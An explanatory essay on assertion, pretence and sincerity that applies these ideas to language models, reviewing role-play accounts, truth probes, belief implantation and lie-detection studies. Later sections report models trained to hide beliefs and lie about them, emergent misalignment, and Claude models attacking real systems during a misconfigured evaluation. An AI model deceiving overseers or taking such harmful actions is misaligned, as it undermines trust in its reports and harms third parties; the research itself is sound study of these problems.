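| A guest mistakes steam for smoke | Yes | Yes | No | Honest error |
| A guest wants the lounge to himself | Yes | No | No | Lie |
| A guest wants the lounge to himself and doesn't know that the kitchen is burning | Yes | No | Yes | Lie that happens to be true |
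| An actor speaks a line in the hotel theatre | No | No | No | Pretended assertion |

Philosophers disagree about whether lying also requires an intention to deceive. A man may deny starting a fire even though he knows everyone in the room saw him do it. He can't expect to fool them, but many people would still call him a liar.

Sincerity can also be hard to judge. Eriksson (2011) describes a widely held view that a sincere speaker's words express a state of mind she actually has. Ichino's Gloria mistakes her belief that Ben is unfaithful for a jealous fantasy. When she denies that anything is wrong, she isn't expressing what she believes, but she isn't trying to mislead anyone either. One could call her sincere because she says what she *thinks* she believes.

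### Content and force

People often say a sentence inside a longer one without asserting it. A hotel manager who says, "If there is a fire, the alarm will ring," is not claiming that there is a fire. But the words "there is a fire" must have the same content here as on their own. Otherwise nobody could combine the manager's statement with the news that there is a fire and conclude that the alarm will ring.

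The logician Gottlob Frege therefore distinguished the content of an utterance from its *force*, which makes it an assertion rather than, say, a question. He drew a matching distinction in thought between merely entertaining a content and judging it to be true, and held that an assertion is the outward sign of a judgement. Tom entertains the content that there is a burglar, while Ruth judges it to be true and then asserts it.

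Force and attitude don't always match. Someone can believe there is a fire and keep quiet, and the guest who wants the lounge to himself asserts that there is one without believing it. Green, in *Assertion and Convention*, also shows that the same words can have different forces. "You will be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat.

### What a novelist does

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compares a report in the *New York Times* with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch, in which a young officer potters in a garden near Dublin in April 1916. Both writers use words with their ordinary meanings. The reporter is making assertions, and Searle holds that someone who makes an assertion is subject to four rules:

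- She commits herself to the truth of what she says.
- She must be able to give evidence or reasons for it.
- What she says must not already be obviously true to both her and her hearer.
- She commits herself to believing it.

The reporter was mistaken or lying if the events in the report never happened, but Murdoch was neither if the officer never existed, because she wasn't committed to his existence.

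According to Searle, Murdoch pretends to make assertions. She does so without trying to deceive anyone, like someone who pretends to be President Nixon in a game of charades rather than to get into the White House. People often pretend to do one thing by really doing another. Children pretend to drive a parked car by turning the steering wheel, and a novelist pretends to make assertions by writing sentences.

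According to Searle, pretended assertion is possible because conventions suspend the rules of assertion without changing what words mean. Novelists aren't lying, because a liar breaks rules that still apply to him. Someone who didn't know these conventions would think novelists were lying.

Searle rejects the rival view that storytelling is a separate kind of speech act, like asserting or asking. He argues that the act a speaker performs depends on what her sentence means, so if novelists used sentences to perform a different act, those sentences would need different meanings and readers would have to relearn the language. Green's example about punctuality suggests a reply, since a prediction can become a threat without any change in what the words mean. Gregory Currie has defended a version of the rival view, on which an author invites readers to imagine what she writes. On both Searle's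 view and Currie's, a storyteller doesn't assert her story.

A novel can also contain real assertions. Searle thinks Tolstoy made one when he opened *Anna Karenina* with a remark about happy and unhappy families. Searle works out what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle didn't make a mistake by writing about a detective who never existed, but he would have made one if he had sent Sherlock Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington by a geographically impossible route.

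People can also make assertions *about* fiction. Searle counts "Holmes never married" as true when it is about the stories, though it is false, or at least not true, as a claim about a real man. When Tom reads his story aloud, he only pretends to assert that there is a burglar in the basement. If he later tells Ruth that there is a burglar in his story, he asserts something true.

Searle concludes that the author's intentions make a text fiction, and that no feature of the text itself does. A reader may not know what those intentions are.

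### The actor who shouts "Fire!"

Perhaps a language could solve this problem with a special sign for assertion. Frege thought that ordinary language had no such sign, so he introduced one into his logical notation. Michael Dummett held that a general convention already connects declarative sentences with assertion.

Davidson (1997), in *Komunikacja i konwencje*, a Polish translation of "Communication and Convention", argues that no convention could do this. He imagines an actor in a scene about a fire who shouts "Fire!" as convincingly as he can and tells everyone to look at the smoke. Then a real fire breaks out in the theatre. The actor repeats the warning to the audience, but nobody believes him. Frege's sign wouldn't help, because the actor would already have been using it as part of his performance.

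Davidson similarly argues that a word meaning "I really believe this" would be useless as a guarantee of sincerity, because every liar would use it. Asserting is a public act, but a speaker can always hide whether they intend to tell the truth, and no convention can guarantee that they do.

Some critics reply that Davidson conflates sincerity with seriousness. A liar speaks seriously, whereas an actor doesn't. People have conventional ways to show that they aren't speaking seriously, such as putting on a play or beginning with "Once upon a time". These usually work, partly because few people have a reason to misuse them. A liar would gain a lot from a sign of sincerity but rarely gains anything by announcing that he is telling a story. Davidson's actor shows the limits of such conventions, because the audience can tell from the stage that most of what they hear is pretence, but not whether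 this particular shout is part of the play.

### How to recognise pretence from outside

The audience needs evidence other than the actor's words. Green distinguishes three parts of the commitment that someone makes by asserting something:

- **Liability.** The speaker is right or wrong depending on whether what she asserted is true.
- **Frankness.** The assertion is sincere only if she believes it.
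- **Fidelity.** She must follow it up, for example by giving strong reasons if someone challenges her. Other candidates are acting as if it is true and letting others rely on it in their own reasoning.

Other speech acts involve different commitments. Someone who conjectures that there is a fire can also be right or wrong, but only has to offer some justification. Someone who supposes that there is a fire isn't wrong if there isn't one, and only has to work out what would follow if there were.

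An observer can't see whether a speaker is sincere, but can often observe how she responds to correction, whether she defends what she said and what she does next. An actor who shouts "Fire!" only as part of a play has no mistake to correct when a stagehand points out that nothing is burning. During the interval he doesn't leave the building or phone home to say that the theatre is on fire. If a real fire starts, he can stop following the script, speak to people in the front row and open the emergency exits, which would make little sense if he were still acting.

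It matters whether the challenge comes from inside or outside the play. If another character asks the actor how he knows there is a fire, he may point to imaginary smoke, just as someone making a real assertion would point to real smoke. An observer learns more by asking him offstage, or by watching what he does when pretending no longer serves the play. When Van Leeuwen's friend Chris got stuck in the mud, his plea for help worked only after he made clear that it wasn't part of their game.

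A liar is harder to detect, because he may defend his claim and act on it while people are watching. If he stays in the lounge after everyone else has left, that suggests he doesn't believe there is a fire. The guest who mistook steam for smoke would pass all these tests, because he believes what he said. The tests therefore give evidence about what a speaker believes or is committed to, not about whether his claim is true.

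Green also describes an actor who deceives someone without making an assertion. The actor is rehearsing a line from *Guys and Dolls* about having gone to a prayer meeting. He knows that an eavesdropper in his closet doesn't realise he is rehearsing and, out of spite, hopes the eavesdropper will think he means it. Under Bernard Williams's definition, the line would be an assertion, because the actor intends to make someone think he believes what he says. Green disagrees, because the actor hasn't *openly* committed himself to anything.

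### An assumption with a label

In formal reasoning, we can use the same sentence as an assumption or as an established conclusion without confusing the two. Someone who says, "Suppose there is a fire," isn't lying even if she knows there isn't one. Marsili (2020), in *Lying, speech acts, and commitment*, accordingly holds that assumptions can never be lies.

In a proof by contradiction, a person assumes the opposite of what she wants to prove and shows that it leads to a contradiction. Suppose the hotel manager has tested the alarm and knows it rings whenever there is a fire. It isn't ringing now, and she wants to prove there is no fire.

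| Line | Statement | Reason | Depends on assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If there is a fire, the alarm is ringing. | Known | None |
| 2 | The alarm is not ringing. | Known | None |
| 3 | There is a fire. | Assumed | 3 |
| 4 | The alarm is ringing. | From 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 5 | The alarm is ringing and is not ringing. | From 2 and 4 | 3 |
| 6 | There is no fire. | Line 3 led to a contradiction | None |

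Line 3 is written like the lines the manager accepts as true, and the rule that produces line 4 works as it would if she had seen flames. Only the last column shows that lines 3 to 5 hold under an assumption. She drops the assumption at line 6 and can assert the conclusion. Without that column, the proof would seem to show both that there is a fire and that there isn't, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

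The proof uses a single code, and its last column acts as an explicit quarantine, much like the quotation marks in Leslie's theory of pretence.

A computer program can keep track of many assumptions at once. In 1986 the computer scientist Johan de Kleer described a method for doing this, called an *assumption-based truth maintenance system*. The program stores each statement with a label that lists the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Suppose that a program monitors the hotel with three devices and makes three assumptions:

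- **A:** the smoke sensor is working.
- **B:** the heat sensor is working.
- **C:** the camera is working.

The smoke sensor reports smoke, the heat sensor reports a normal temperature, and the camera shows flames. For simplicity, suppose a working device is never wrong about whether there is a fire. The program would then proceed as follows.

1. If A is true, there is a fire. The program stores *there is a fire* with the label {A}.
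2. If B is true, there is no fire. It stores *there is no fire* with the label {B}.
3. A and B together lead to a contradiction, so it records {A, B} as a combination that cannot hold. De Kleer called such a combination a "nogood".
4. C is another way to reach the conclusion that there is a fire, so the label of *there is a fire* becomes {A} or {C}. The program also records {B, C} as a nogood.
5. If there is a fire, the guests should leave. The program stores *the guests should leave* with the same label, {A} or {C}.

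The program can store both *there is a fire* and *there is no fire* without treating either as established. If an engineer then confirms that the heat sensor is working, the program rules out A and C and concludes that there is no fire. It doesn't have to repeat its earlier reasoning, because the labels already show what depends on what.

These labels work where Frege's sign failed because they record what a statement depends on, not whether anyone sincerely asserts it. The rules of the system determine how the labels pass from one step to the next. An actor playing a mathematician could write the manager's proof on a blackboard, with every entry in the last column correct, and assert none of it.

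### The role-play view of language models

A *large language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It may write "There is a fire" in a play a user has asked for, or in answer to a question about a photograph of a burning house. The surrounding text usually makes the difference clear, as a stage does for an actor. But the sentence has no label like de Kleer's, and no fixed rule ensures that what the model derives from a supposition stays marked as supposed.

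Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose describing a chatbot's behaviour as role-play, so that people can use ordinary psychological words about the chatbot without attributing to the model human characteristics it lacks. They apply the idea to apparent deception and apparent self-awareness. If a chatbot gives a false fire warning, for example, one could say the *character* is lying or honestly mistaken, without saying that the model itself has lied or made an error.

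This view fits how easily models switch between characters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives the example of a model that can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and, when playing Aristotle, assert the opposite. A person who sincerely asserted both would have to withdraw one, but the model is more like an actor with parts in two plays.

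But the comparison with an actor raises a difficulty. An actor has his own beliefs, which guide him when a real fire breaks out. Searle also holds that nobody can pretend without intending to. If a language model has no intentions, then it neither makes assertions nor pretends to make them. Shanahan and colleagues can accept this, because they offer role-play as a way of describing behaviour. But the role-play view alone doesn't show that a model's outputs are pretended assertions in Searle's sense.

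Some philosophers conclude that a chatbot's users are the ones engaged in make-believe. On this view, the chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless because it has no communicative intentions and doesn't follow the conventions of language. People treat the outputs as if they had meaning, and can still learn from them, much as they learn from scientific instruments.

### Playing a role and realising it

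Sturgeon and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers with sharpening the distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it. An actor can play a chess champion without being good at chess, but a program that "plays the role" of one by beating strong players really is good at chess. The question is whether asserting is more like winning at chess or like acting a part in a play.

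In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the models we interact with can be understood as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". The prefix leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires. One could similarly call a chatbot's statement quasi-sincere if it matched the chatbot's quasi-beliefs. A quasi-belief that there is a fire should affect more than one of the chatbot's statements, for instance by leading it to advise against using the lift.

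Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this postpones the important question. ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that often turned users' remarks into questions, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon thinks language models seem to differ from ELIZA in kind, not just in degree, and that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model's beliefs are real. The objection is strong if assertion requires a real belief or intention. It matters less if assertion is a matter of public commitments, because ELIZA couldn't defend a claim about a fire or work out its consequences, and a language model often can.

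Commitments seem to require a speaker who still exists when someone asks her to defend what she said. Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that chatbots only create an illusion of such a speaker. One step of a conversation may run in a data centre in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, and only the written record connects them. If Birch is right, the system that produced "There is a fire" may not be the one that answers "How do you know?"

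In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that Birch is wrong to look for the character inside a particular model. They think a character is plausibly a real pattern in the conversation between the user and one or more models. Following Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it lets people predict its behaviour efficiently, accurately and robustly. Chalmers likewise ties the quasi-agent to the memory thread of a conversation rather than to particular hardware.

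Keeling and Street compare this with a game of *Dungeons & Dragons* in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. The characters don't have minds of their own. Treating them as if they did would predict much of the game, but an explanation that needs only the minds of Roberta and Callum is simpler and more robust. When Roberta announces, as the queen, that the castle is on fire, she is pretending to assert it. Keeling and Street reject both the idea that a chatbot's user is pretending alone and the idea that a minded model is playing a mindless character, so they argue that the chatbot's character can't be explained away in a similar way. If they are right, the character itself could be sincere.

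This argument depends on Dennett's view of belief, which Keeling and Street adopt without trying to prove. It also assumes that there is no better explanation in terms of the model. A critic could say that the model has fairly stable dispositions across all its characters, and that these explain the conversation much as Roberta's mind explains the queen's behavior.

### The case for and against machine assertion

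What Dung and Thormann (2026) call "inflationists" hold that mental states play a key role in explaining what language models can do. An inflationist could say that a model asserts sincerely when it produces a statement because it believes it. But one can also argue that models make assertions without settling whether they have beliefs. Many philosophers define assertion in terms of commitment to truth, an approach Marsili develops in *The definition of assertion*. When a user asks whether it is safe to put water on burning oil, the chatbot's answer is right or wrong. The user can ask for reasons, point out a mistake and rely on the answer in deciding what to do. Green sees assertion as a practice that developed because it helps people share reliable information, and the chatbot's answer serves that purpose.

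Against this, Green thinks that asserting requires a speaker to commit herself openly and intentionally. A sleepwalker who says, "It's raining outside," hasn't asserted anything, although the sentence may be true and someone may take an umbrella because of it. A language model could be like the sleepwalker. A person who asserts something false may also lose credibility, which gives her a reason to be careful, and it is unclear whether a model has anything to lose. Any commitment might then belong to the company that runs the chatbot, as it belongs to the hotel when a recorded message warns guests of a fire. However, the hotel chose the words of its message, and perhaps nobody at the company ever considered the chatbot's sentence.

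Unlike a sleepwalker, a model can also defend its answer, withdraw it or explain that an earlier sentence belonged to a story. Such behaviour distinguishes an actor who means what he says from one who doesn't, but it is weaker evidence in a model, because the question itself may prompt the response. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers in the 1970s thought the chimpanzee Nim was using sign language, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs. Similarly, asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" might lead it to withdraw true and false statements equally often. Its withdrawals are evidence of commitment to the truth only if it withdraws false statements more readily than true ones.

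The concept of assertion may not settle the matter. Green points out that a practice that developed through cultural evolution need not have rules precise enough for difficult cases nobody foresaw, and a fluent speaker whose intentions are in doubt is such a case. A narrower question is whether a model internally distinguishes "There is a fire" in a play from the same sentence in an answer, as de Kleer's program would with its labels. Researchers can't tell from the text alone, for the reason Davidson gave, but they can also examine the model's internal activity.

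## Role-play and belief in language models

Researchers have two ways of testing whether a language model treats "There is a fire" differently in a play and in a warning. They can examine the numbers the model computes as it processes the sentence, or continue the conversation and see whether the model stands by the sentence and reasons from it. Sturgeon and colleagues use both methods in their study of role-play. They call the results a model's "beliefs" as shorthand, without claiming that it literally has any.

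### How a truth probe works

A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. It updates these lists, called *activations*, in a series of stages called layers. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole sentence. A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that uses activations to separate true statements from false ones. Researchers build one in four steps.

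1. They collect statements whose truth is settled, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Sturgeon and colleagues used 800 true statements and 800 false ones.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations, *h*, at its last token in one chosen layer.
3. They search for a set of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, that make the following number close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).
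4. They apply the same weights to new statements.

The probe receives only the model's activations, not the text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim she is considering.

Raw scores from different models are not comparable, so Sturgeon and colleagues put them on a common scale. If *s* is a statement's score, and *F* and *T* are the average scores of known false and known true statements, the rescaled score is:

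z = (s − F) / (T − F)

A typical false statement then scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. If training a model raises a statement's score from 0.38 to 0.43, the *lift* is 0.05, or a twentieth of the distance from false to true.

### How researchers test belief depth

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term *belief depth* for how much a claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. One false claim it uses is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that holds this claim deeply should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven and take the higher temperature into account when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. It should also stick to the claim when a second model argues against it, and a truth probe should classify the claim as true.

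Sturgeon and colleagues use two shorter tests of behaviour. In both, they write the claim into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer. In the *challenge* test, the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the *generalisation* test, the user asks a further question whose answer depends on the claim. Another language model judges whether the tested model defended the claim or reasoned consistently with it.

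### Fifteen people from the past

Sturgeon and colleagues studied ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they generated 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed. Darwin's included the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. They matched these with 120 statements on similar topics that the person would have known to be false. Since all the statements are false, a difference in scores between the two sets can't come from a difference in truth.

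The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers repeated the central ones on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They tried several ways of producing a persona. The simplest was an instruction describing the character. Another was to put up to 32 biographical questions and answers into the conversation, without naming the person. In *persona fine-tuning*, they trained the model further on 300 answers written in character. Open Character Training, a longer process, first trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then trains it on self-descriptions in that voice.

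When the researchers asked the model for its name, birthplace and occupation, it answered in character every time after a simple instruction and 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning. So if its truth scores stayed the same, a failure to play the character would not explain why.

For comparison, the researchers tested *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. After they trained Llama on bad medical advice, 6% of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions were harmful. They then gave it false statements in 13 categories, from denials of historical atrocities to simple geographical errors. The results for Llama were as follows.

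| Training | Shift in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The truth scores in the table measure slightly different things. The figure for character training is how much more the scores rose for statements the persona would have believed than for matched falsehoods. In a later layer, this figure was +0.201. The figure for emergent misalignment covers only statements that deny atrocities or praise their perpetrators, whereas the behavioural rates beside it cover all 13 categories. The large gap between persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment is still clear. When the researchers trained a character with the same method and number of examples as the misaligned model, the misaligned model had the larger rise in truth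 score (0.44 against 0.17) and defended its claims far more often (46% against 3%).

Qwen showed the same order with smaller shifts: +0.04 for persona fine-tuning, +0.089 for character training and +0.15 for emergent misalignment.

Playing a character had some effect on the probe's scores. Instructions and biographical facts lowered the scores of most statements, true and false alike, but they lowered the persona's own false beliefs least. Some of this effect had little to do with the persona. On Llama, 32 biographical facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88 on the probe's raw scale between the persona's beliefs and the matched falsehoods, but 32 neutral encyclopedia-style facts also produced a gap of about a third of a point. Summerfield and colleagues recommend controls like this before anyone describes a model in mental terms.

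### Separate storage

If a model kept its role separate from its beliefs, playing Darwin should change what it says but not what it represents as true. Persona fine-tuning comes close to this. After fine-tuning, the persona's false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, while statements that are true today and that the persona would also have accepted scored 0.86.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a second probe to separate the persona's false beliefs from the matched falsehoods. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's. So Llama seems to represent what Darwin would have accepted separately from what is true, much as a reader keeps what is true in a novel separate from what is true in reality. But the second probe may have detected a simpler difference, such as that between an old theory and a made-up historical event.

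A low truth score is also evidence of a separate "box" in Nichols and Stich's sense only if it goes with different behaviour.

Character training seems to weaken the separation, because it changed the scores of truths as well as falsehoods. Llama's scores fell for modern discoveries that the persona's contemporaries would have rejected, and it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often after training. The size of the shift depends on the probe. When the researchers reused a probe trained on the original model instead of training a new one, the extra rise in scores for the persona's beliefs shrank from 0.201 to about 0.04. They attribute most of this drop to calibration, since the rise reappeared when they kept the old probe's direction and reset only its scale.

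### Inference inside and outside the role

Reasoning from a claim is weak evidence of believing it, since people also reason from what they only imagine. A model could therefore reason from Darwin's claims 70% of the time while only role-playing as Darwin.

The tests don't exclude this, because the researchers challenged the personas while the instruction to be Darwin was still in place. "Are you sure?" was therefore addressed to the character, and an actor playing Darwin could defend the aether without believing in it. A better test would be to end the role-play, ask the same questions again and see which answers change.

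After persona fine-tuning, however, the model did worse than a good actor. When challenged, it usually withdrew the claim, often while still speaking as the character. It wasn't giving way to every challenge, because 65% of the time it defended statements that are true today and that the persona would also have accepted. A child who knows that a cup is empty can go on treating it as full, but here the model's modern information seems to have leaked into the role. Its low scores are evidence that it didn't believe the claims, but they also suggest that it didn't reason very thoroughly from what it was pretending.

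The misaligned model had no historical character to play, so its defence of false claims is harder to explain as acting. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that it wasn't simply stubborn either, because it defended true statements only 35% of the time. But it defended false statements in every category, including simple errors whose truth scores had hardly changed, such as the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany. Some of the 56% must therefore reflect a general tendency to defend falsehoods rather than a new belief that particular atrocities never happened.

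### Facts that researchers implant

Slocum and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time, and compared three methods. The first stated the claim in a very persuasive prompt. The second edited the parts of the model associated with a particular fact. The third, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, trained the model on tens of thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted.

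Editing worked poorly. A persuasive prompt led the model to use the claim in tasks and in indirect reasoning, but the model often abandoned it under pressure. Training on documents had deeper effects, and the model mostly kept to the claim even when the researchers told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In a separate test with Qwen 3 32B, longer reasoning made little difference.

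Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If a person did this, we might say she was taking the law for granted in her calculations without believing it, like the builder who assumes high prices when he draws up a budget.

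An ordinary truth probe did not distinguish prompting from training on documents. With both methods, it usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most obvious falsehoods. The probe results therefore suggested that prompting had produced belief, even though the model's behaviour under pressure did not suggest this.

In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and searched for any single direction that separated true from false on topics left out of the search. The resulting probe exposed most of the implanted falsehoods and missed only highly plausible ones about recent events. One part of the probe responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some implanted claims a little like suppositions. The researchers are cautious about this interpretation because another part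 responded to how normal a text was, and the documents they generated for training contained unusually many words expressing surprise. A probe could have detected that trace of the training rather than any disbelief.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the deeper effect without retraining a model for every claim. They trained Qwen 3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a label stating the fact. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in the label as something it knew, instead of playing the role of a model that believed it. They therefore counted a response as a success only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the label. Without this training, the model often went along with a labelled fact but almost always said where the fact came from. In the terms used for fiction,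 its answers had the form "according to the label, p", and the training was meant to make it simply assert "p".

On simple questions about new facts, the success rate rose from 9% for the untrained model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Sutradhar and Roger also used a method that translates activations in the middle of the model into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent when the untrained model processed a false fact in the label, but not after training. When challenged, the trained model still abandoned the facts more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

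In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not mentioning the label, and the model mentioned it less often. They point out that this makes the success rate harder to trust, because the training directly targeted the behaviour that the rate measures. A model can learn to leave out the words "according to the label" without changing how it treats the fact.

### Truth or something that resembles it

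The main objection to truth probes is that they may track some other property that usually correlates with truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier type of probe and found that it classified scientific statements correctly 82% of the time. When they added negations, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. Training the probe on the original scientific statements and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy only to 57%. The probe may have learned to detect something like "true and contains no negation".

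Researchers can fix that fault. Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism prompted others to look for directions that also work on negated statements, and Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on statements from one of these later projects. But the problem is more general, because people can train a probe only on statements they are sure are true or false. For those statements, the label "true" would almost always match "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community".

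One attempt to avoid this uses logical coherence instead of labelled examples. It looks for a direction on which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann show that this can't single out truth either. Take any statement *x* and any property *P*, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

because one side of the "+" is simply the negation of the other. "True and commonly believed" therefore passes the test as well as "true" does. In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein add the example "true at world *w*", where *w* is some possible way things could be. This matters for the comparison with imagining, because a consistent story also describes a way things could be. A probe that measured only coherence could give a well-constructed fiction the same score as the facts.

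Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions. It should be accurate on questions the model could be expected to get right, be coherent across related statements, and take the same form for every subject, from geography to arithmetic. The model should also use it to produce its output, which is the condition closest to functional accounts of human belief.

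Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track coherence or likelihood, but offer evidence that the probes measure something related to behaviour. They paired 1,800 statements with the outcomes of the challenge test after persona fine-tuning. The model defended about 7% of statements whose truth score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. Truth scores correlated only weakly with whether the model defended a statement (r = 0.21), accounting for about 4% of the variation, but the correlation was positive for 14 of the 15 personas.

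Plausibility could also explain this result, since a plausible falsehood might both score higher and be easier to defend. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the change in each score after training, and found a slightly weaker correlation (r = 0.15). This partly answers the objection that some statements were more plausible from the start, but training on Darwin's voice could also make Victorian ideas more plausible to the model. The misaligned model, whose truth scores shifted the most, showed no such correlation.

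Changing the activations directly would be a stronger test of whether the model uses what the probe measures. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which pushing activations along a truth direction made a model's answers more truthful.

### Truth scores that follow the role

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the same push could alter a model's answers in opposite ways at different points in a conversation. They also trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. After someone told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed too, so it had apparently learned to detect which answer the situation called for.

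The researchers retrained the probe to give correct results on opposite day and then replayed longer conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness, and in another, a model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. On questions about the topic of the conversation, the wrong answers scored as more factual than the right ones. Scores for basic science questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, hardly changed.

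When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. If the scores measured belief, the model would be changing its mind with every speech. Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. In Herrmann and Levinstein's terms, the probe could be tracking what is true in the world as the current speaker describes it.

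Openly fictional stories moved the scores much less than the conversations did. The scores hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model. So it matters whether the model speaks *as* a character, like an actor immersed in a part, or tells a story *about* one, like a novelist. An immersed actor stays aware of the camera, but nobody has shown that the model keeps a second, unchanged record of the facts on the disputed topic. Its scores for basic science did stay stable, which shows that the role doesn't change everything.

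These reversals are hard to reconcile with the small shifts that Sturgeon and colleagues found when they prompted a model to play a historical figure. One possible explanation is that Lampinen and colleagues asked about claims the conversation had just discussed at length, while Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model an identity and left it to infer what that person would have believed. Slocum and colleagues' prompts that argued for a particular claim also made the probe classify it as true. If this explanation is right, repeating a claim in a conversation changes its truth score more than adopting a character does.

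### Models that conceal what they represent

A model playing a role may assert things it doesn't believe, and a model that lies may also hide something it does believe. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that false output alone doesn't show which is happening. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might still represent it as blue, or might have come to represent it as green. It might also have learned the sentence as a reflex, without representing the sky as either colour. The claim would then be neither a lie nor a sincere mistake, and would hardly count as pretence.

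Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One secretly believes that the user is female. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, the model reasons that the user is a woman and chooses the feminine form "allée". But when the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender. This model reasons from a belief it denies having, whereas a model fine-tuned on a persona asserts the character's claims but seldom reasons from them.

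Two types of probe and a classifier based on word probabilities did poorly on the models trained to lie. Their median accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models that were only prompted to lie. Another language model that read the trained models' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They also warn that some prompts meant to produce lies, especially role-play prompts, may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, so the good results on prompted lies are somewhat uncertain too.

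Asking a model whether its own statements are truthful can work about as well as more elaborate methods. When Anthropic had models classify their statements this way, they scored 0.82 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Berger (2026) points out in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. A probe that looks for falsehoods is poorly suited to catching them.

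### Acting on a false description of the setting

Most of these experiments concern what models write in conversation. Slocum and colleagues also give models practical tasks, such as programming an oven, but none of these tasks has an equivalent of the hungry child stopping short of biting the mud pie.

A model that works on computers can issue the same commands whether it is pretending to act or really acting. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes security evaluations in which evaluators told Anthropic's Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four runs.

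The Next Web concludes that the model believed what the evaluators had told it. If so, a false belief about the setting turned an exercise into a real attack, which fits Van Leeuwen's view that beliefs about the setting determine when make-believe may guide action. But the passage it quotes from Anthropic's report describes only what the evaluators told Claude, not what Claude believed. The models were also running without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so they might have issued the same commands even if they had known the targets were real. To find out, evaluators could run the same task in a properly isolated environment, tell some copies of the model that the targets are simulated and others that they are real, and compare their actions.
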